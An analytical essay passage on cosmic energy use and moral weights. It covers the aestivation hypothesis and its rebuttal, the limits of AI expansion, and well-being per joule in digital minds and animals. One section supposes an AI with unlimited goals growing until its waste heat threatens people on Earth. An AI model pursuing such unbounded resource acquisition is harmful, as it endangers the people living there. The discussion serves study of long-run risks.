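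Waiting that long would take extraordinary patience. A civilisation that discounted the future by even one ten-billionth a year would value the gain from waiting less than what it could have had at once. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mind that switched itself off wouldn't experience the wait. They also assume that civilisations can coordinate well enough to stop their members from using the energy early, and can defend it from others for hundreds of billions of years. Stars would keep burning in the meantime, but this would turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light.

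Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the reasoning contains a mistake about thermodynamics. Bennett is a pioneer of reversible computing, and Riedel is the physicist who told Open Philanthropy that the brain was unlikely to be near the Landauer limit. They hold that the resource a computer uses up is order, or negentropy, which is the difference between a system's present entropy and the highest entropy it could have. Erasing one bit of memory takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

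The energy cost in the Landauer limit arises when a machine pushes its entropy into surroundings that are already as disordered as they can be, such as the background radiation. But the universe today is full of things that aren't in that state. Take a store of heat at 600 kelvin and another at 300. Letting one joule flow from the first to the second raises their total entropy by

1/300 − 1/600 = 1/600 joules per kelvin

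An ideal engine running between the two stores could erase about 1.7 × 10²⁰ bits, with the bits' entropy going into the cooler store. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky. All the energy stays in the two stores, so the civilisation loses nothing by computing now and can still use that energy later, with a colder sky as the heat sink.

According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting makes sense only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to the same temperature. Until then, a civilisation whose own stores had all reached the same temperature could take over more matter, build a container from it to enclose some of the background radiation, and use that radiation as another store. The cooling sky therefore gives it an extra reason to expand, because even inert matter can be made into such containers.

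The rebuttal seems right about the principle, though it assumes nearly perfect engines and insulation. Bennett and colleagues also warn that a realistic model of the expanding universe might undermine both sides, since the background radiation may not absorb heat as either side assumes. The dispute matters less for expansion, because in the original hypothesis civilisations spread out and secure resources before they go to sleep. Both sides therefore expect a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible to expand first.

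### Rate, place and size

Gains from expansion and efficiency can both be measured in doublings. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses about 7 million times as much energy per operation as the Landauer minimum for one bit. A machine that went from the brain's efficiency to that minimum would do 7 million times as much with the same power, a gain of 23 doublings. Collecting the Sun's whole output would provide 44 doublings. The galaxies within reach at 99% of the speed of light contain roughly 10²⁰ stars, which would add about 67 more. Reversible computing and better algorithms could extend the gains from efficiency, but an AI with an unlimited goal would have no reason to choose between efficiency and expansion.

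In the first few decades, the rate of expansion would depend on how fast factories could copy themselves and on what governments allowed. Physics would first limit where the AI could grow. After six to ten doublings, the heat from further growth on Earth would start to threaten the people living there, and the machines would have to stop growing or go elsewhere. An AI would lose little in the long run by leaving, since it could use the Sun's output, but at one doubling a year it would have only about a decade to build an industry in space. Once it was using all of the Sun's output, the speed of light would slow its growth again, and the expansion of the universe would fix its final size. For people on Earth, the heat limit is the one that matters, because an AI would reach it while using less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's power.

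## Well-being per unit of resource in people, animals and digital minds

An AI that collected the Sun's entire energy output could use it for any of its goals, including creating minds that enjoy being alive. Many philosophers would consider well-being the most important result, since food, computing and growth are useful only if they improve someone's life. If digital minds can be conscious, some might get far more well-being from each joule than people do, and people might then struggle to justify keeping resources for themselves.

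### The utility monster

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the utility monster, which Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total well-being. The monster always gains more from a sacrifice than its victims lose, so utilitarianism seems to require people to give it everything.

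The monster needn't be much more efficient than people for this to follow. Suppose people get h units of well-being from each unit of resources and the monster gets m. If there are R units in all and the monster receives x of them, total well-being is

mx + h(R − x) = hR + (m − h)x

If the monster's well-being per unit of resource (m) is even slightly larger than a human's (h), total well-being is highest when the monster has everything. This assumes that m and h stay constant, but for a single person they don't, because a second dinner adds less than the first. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life worth millions of times as much as the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population could produce the same result. Digital minds could avoid diminishing returns in this way, because extra resources could go to new copies instead of to a mind that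 already has plenty.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom don't distinguish between one mind that outweighs people and many minds that do so collectively. That seems right. The distinction matters for Nozick's argument, because a million beings with ordinary claims aren't a utility monster, but it matters less for well-being per joule, which doesn't depend on how many minds the well-being is divided among.

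### How digital minds could get more from a joule

Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman well-being. The simplest is copying, which would let a population of digital minds multiply until it ran out of chips or energy. Copying raises total well-being but not efficiency, since two copies use twice as much power as one. It also makes minds easy to replace, so owners might keep erasing old versions to make room for new ones. A mind that could have lived for centuries but got only a week would have a strong claim to more time.

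Digital minds gain efficiency because they don't need houses or cars, and virtual goods take few resources to produce. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life per joule. If the person uses 100 watts, each digital mind would have to run on 0.8 watts, far less than a human brain uses, but if the person uses 10,000 watts, each could use 83.

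Digital minds might also think thousands or even millions of times faster than people, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year. But Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice as much hardware, at least at first. Power use would probably rise about as much, so well-being per joule would stay roughly the same. Speed matters more to those who think we owe benefits only to minds that already exist, because it gives an existing mind more life without creating anyone new.

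Designers could also make digital minds' experience more pleasant by leaving out limits that evolution gave people. Hunger, boredom and tolerance stop any pleasure from lasting. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman named two extremes. Hedonium is computing hardware arranged to produce the most pleasure per joule, and dolorium is the same for pain. He expects the two to be equally efficient because they require similar awareness, memory and decision-making. One commenter objected that pain is easier to produce because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to injury and that designers needn't copy the link.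 Knutsson's (2017) reply focuses on the symmetry claim and doesn't dispute that minds could feel more pleasure and pain than people can. Efficient misery is therefore as possible as efficient happiness, and Shulman and Bostrom want safeguards against it even if the safeguards leave people somewhat worse off.

The remaining main route is to give minds preferences that are easy to satisfy. On some accounts, well-being is getting what one wants, and a designer could build a mind that wants only for a certain red button to be pressed once. If a preference is just whatever best explains a system's behaviour, the mind wouldn't need to be conscious. Many philosophers would not count satisfying such trivial wants as well-being, but a mind could instead want friendship and knowledge and find them easily in a virtual world.

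Making a preference superhumanly strong is harder. In standard decision theory, an agent with the utility function u makes the same choices as one with au + b, for any positive a and any constant b. Multiplying a mind's utilities by a million therefore doesn't show that it wants anything a million times as much as a person does. Comparing the strength of their preferences requires a further rule, and the choice of rule can determine who counts as a super-beneficiary.

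### One kilowatt and a hundred years

Suppose a digital mind uses 1 kilowatt and lives 100 subjective years in each calendar year, each as good as a year of a person's life. It uses about 8,800 kilowatt-hours a calendar year, or 88 for each subjective year. A person's body, at 100 watts, uses 880 kilowatt-hours a year, and a person's share of a rich society's energy use, at 10,000 watts, is 88,000. The digital mind therefore has 10 times as much well-being per unit of energy as the person if only the body's energy is counted, and 1,000 times as much if the person's share of society's energy is counted.

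| Assumption | Advantage over a person at 100 W | Advantage over a person at 10,000 W |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 10 | 1,000 |
| Each subjective year is ten times as good | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 kW supports only one subjective year per calendar year | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 kW of B200 chips, at Carlsmith's central estimate | 0.45 | 45 |
| 1% chance that the mind is conscious (expected value) | 0.1 | 10 |
| The mind isn't conscious | 0 | 0 |

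If a kilowatt supported 100 subjective years per calendar year, a mind running at human speed would need just 10 watts, half as much as a brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind and the B200's rated 8-bit speed, a kilowatt would support only about 4.5 subjective years per calendar year, fewer than the same power would support in human bodies. If a mind needed only 10¹³ FLOP/s, it would get 45 times as many subjective years from the same energy as a person. However, Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to match the brain's performance, and a conscious mind might need more or less.

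The 10,000-watt figure also calls for caution, because it again includes a whole society's energy use for the person, while the digital mind's figure includes only the machine's own power. Some of what people enjoy, such as warm homes and travel, depends on that wider use. But few would claim that it makes life in a rich country nearly a hundred times as good as a forager's, so by this measure rich societies produce well-being inefficiently. Much of the machine's advantage in the last column comes from that inefficiency.

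### Small animals

The size of a mind could also affect its efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if a mind's well-being grows more slowly than its resource use, many tiny minds would produce the most well-being from the same resources, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best.

Animals allow a rough test. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, covers 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, on a scale where a human's range is 1. The researchers searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal feels, combined the results in several models, and reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the species feels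 nothing. They also adjusted for evidence that some animals experience time faster than people do.

Kleiber's law estimates an animal's resting power from its mass. Dividing these welfare ranges by that power gives a rough welfare range per watt. The masses are typical values, and the brackets give the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| | Mass | Resting power | Welfare range | Welfare range per watt (person = 1) |
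|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 kg | 82 W | 1 | 1 |
| Pig | 100 kg | 108 W | 0.515 (0.005–1.031) | 0.4 (0.004–0.8) |
| Chicken | 2 kg | 5.7 W | 0.332 (0.002–0.869) | 5 (0.03–13) |
| Shrimp | 20 g | 0.18 W | 0.031 (0–1.149) | 14 (0–520) |
| Bee | 0.1 g | 0.0034 W | 0.071 (0–0.461) | 1,700 (0–11,000) |

Bees rank far ahead because a bee needs about 24,000 times less power than a person, while its estimated welfare range is only 14 times smaller. The power figures for shrimp and bees are crude because they come from Kleiber's law, which describes mammals. A resting cold-blooded animal uses less power than the law predicts, and a flying bee uses much more. But bees would still lead at the median even with a tenfold error.

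A different assumption about welfare would change the result. A bee has about a million neurons and a person 86 billion. If welfare range were proportional to neuron count, a bee would have only about 0.3 times a person's welfare range per watt. Herculano-Houzel found that neurons use similar amounts of energy in the six rodents and primates she compared, so those species would all have about the same welfare range per joule of brain energy. Rethink Priorities argues against relying on neuron counts alone, but whether small animals have more welfare range per watt than people depends largely on whether it is estimated from neurons or behavioural traits.

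*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* points out that the project's median estimates are close to the percentage of the behavioural traits a species shows multiplied by its chance of being sentient. Rethink Priorities scored most traits as present or absent, although many come in degrees, so parental care counts as present in both chickens and humans. Rethink Priorities concedes this and finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but it left the result because it knew no principled way to correct it. It calls the estimates placeholders. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, praises the project as the most comprehensive attempt so far but thinks many people put too much confidence in the numbers.

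The estimates also assume that only pleasure and pain matter. Rethink Priorities thinks that dropping this assumption might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, which would still leave the bee's figure hundreds of times higher than the human one.

An animal with a wide welfare range can still have a bad life. Insects have many offspring, most of which die young, so an average insect's life might contain more pain than pleasure. In that case, bees would produce a lot of suffering per unit of resource, and feeding more of them would make the world worse.

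If small animals had good lives, though, utilitarianism could favour creating them instead of people. Sebo (2023) calls this the "rebugnant conclusion", after Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Sebo accepts it in theory, but he thinks that in practice people know too little about making insects happy, and that humanity has to survive for anyone to spread good lives beyond Earth. He expects that artificial minds running on solar power could then achieve more than any biological population.

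### Doubts about counting well-being this way

Any claim about pleasure in digital minds depends on whether they can feel anything. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, stress that nobody knows what consciousness is, which beings have it or how to test for it. Many theories precise enough to apply to computers also seem to imply that extremely simple programs are conscious. If such a theory were right, the most efficient way to produce well-being might be to run a vast number of trivial programs. Some readers would take this as a reason to reject the theory.

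One response to uncertainty is to be cautious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that denying the feelings of a being that has them tends to do more harm than attributing feelings to one that lacks them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that the safe choice depends on which mistake one most wants to avoid. This matters especially when sharing resources, because giving food or land to machines that feel nothing would hurt people for no benefit.

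Expected-value reasoning can also lead to extreme conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. If each had a millionth of a person's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity would equal that of 10¹³ people, over 1,000 times the human population. Even if the chance of this were 10%, insects would outweigh humanity more than a hundredfold in expectation. The two philosophers don't say whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

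People who believe in rights can reject the premise that we must maximise anything. On many such views, giving away your own property is generous but optional, and taking someone else's is wrong even if it does more good. Shulman and Bostrom reply that ordinary ideas of equality could still leave existing people worse off. If a government pays a basic income of $20,000 a year to ten million people, and 990 million digital minds gain an equal right to it, the same budget pays everyone only $200 a year. Equal voting rights would also let the digital minds decide what happens to the rest of people's property.

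Others hold that morality is about making existing people happy rather than creating more happy people. On this view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to create them if they would harm people already alive. The strict version also implies, awkwardly, that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. A milder version gives extra weight to existing people but still counts everyone else. Once digital minds exist, neither version gives much reason to favor humans over them, because they then have the claims of existing beings too.

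### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and people get 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. They think it could be over 90% as good for people as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, shared among eight billion people, would give each about 5 × 10¹² watts, a quarter of what all humanity uses now. But a ten-thousandth of the energy used on Earth today is only a quarter of a watt per person, and food alone takes 100 watts. Total energy use would have to grow 400-fold before a ten-thousandth of it matched the energy in people's food, and that would bring the planet close to the level at which waste heat alone warms it by 6 kelvin. People would therefore need a much larger share until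 most digital minds lived away from Earth.

To protect that share without discriminating against machines, Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that would also be fair to people in the same position. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births or make parents prove they could support their children. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share one vote with their copies. Applying such rules to digital minds is consistent with the principle that beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

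Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are suspicious of any arrangement that puts humans above every animal but allows nothing to rank above humans. Shulman and Bostrom partly share this worry and note that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. They still think a protected human share is defensible, much as societies support elderly and disabled people whose care is expensive.

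Keeping the agreement would be harder than reaching it, because digital minds would soon outnumber people and think faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. They respond to the objection that this manufactures consent by arguing that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there is no natural default to respect. This addresses the concern about interference, but not the worry that programmers would choose whatever preferences suited themselves.

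Competition could also undo the arrangement. A commenter on Shulman's 2012 post argued that if colonisation were a free-for-all, minds that spent their resources on pleasure would lose out to minds that spent them on reproducing. Minds that set resources aside for people would lose out in the same way, so the arrangement would need limits on copying that every group of digital minds obeyed.
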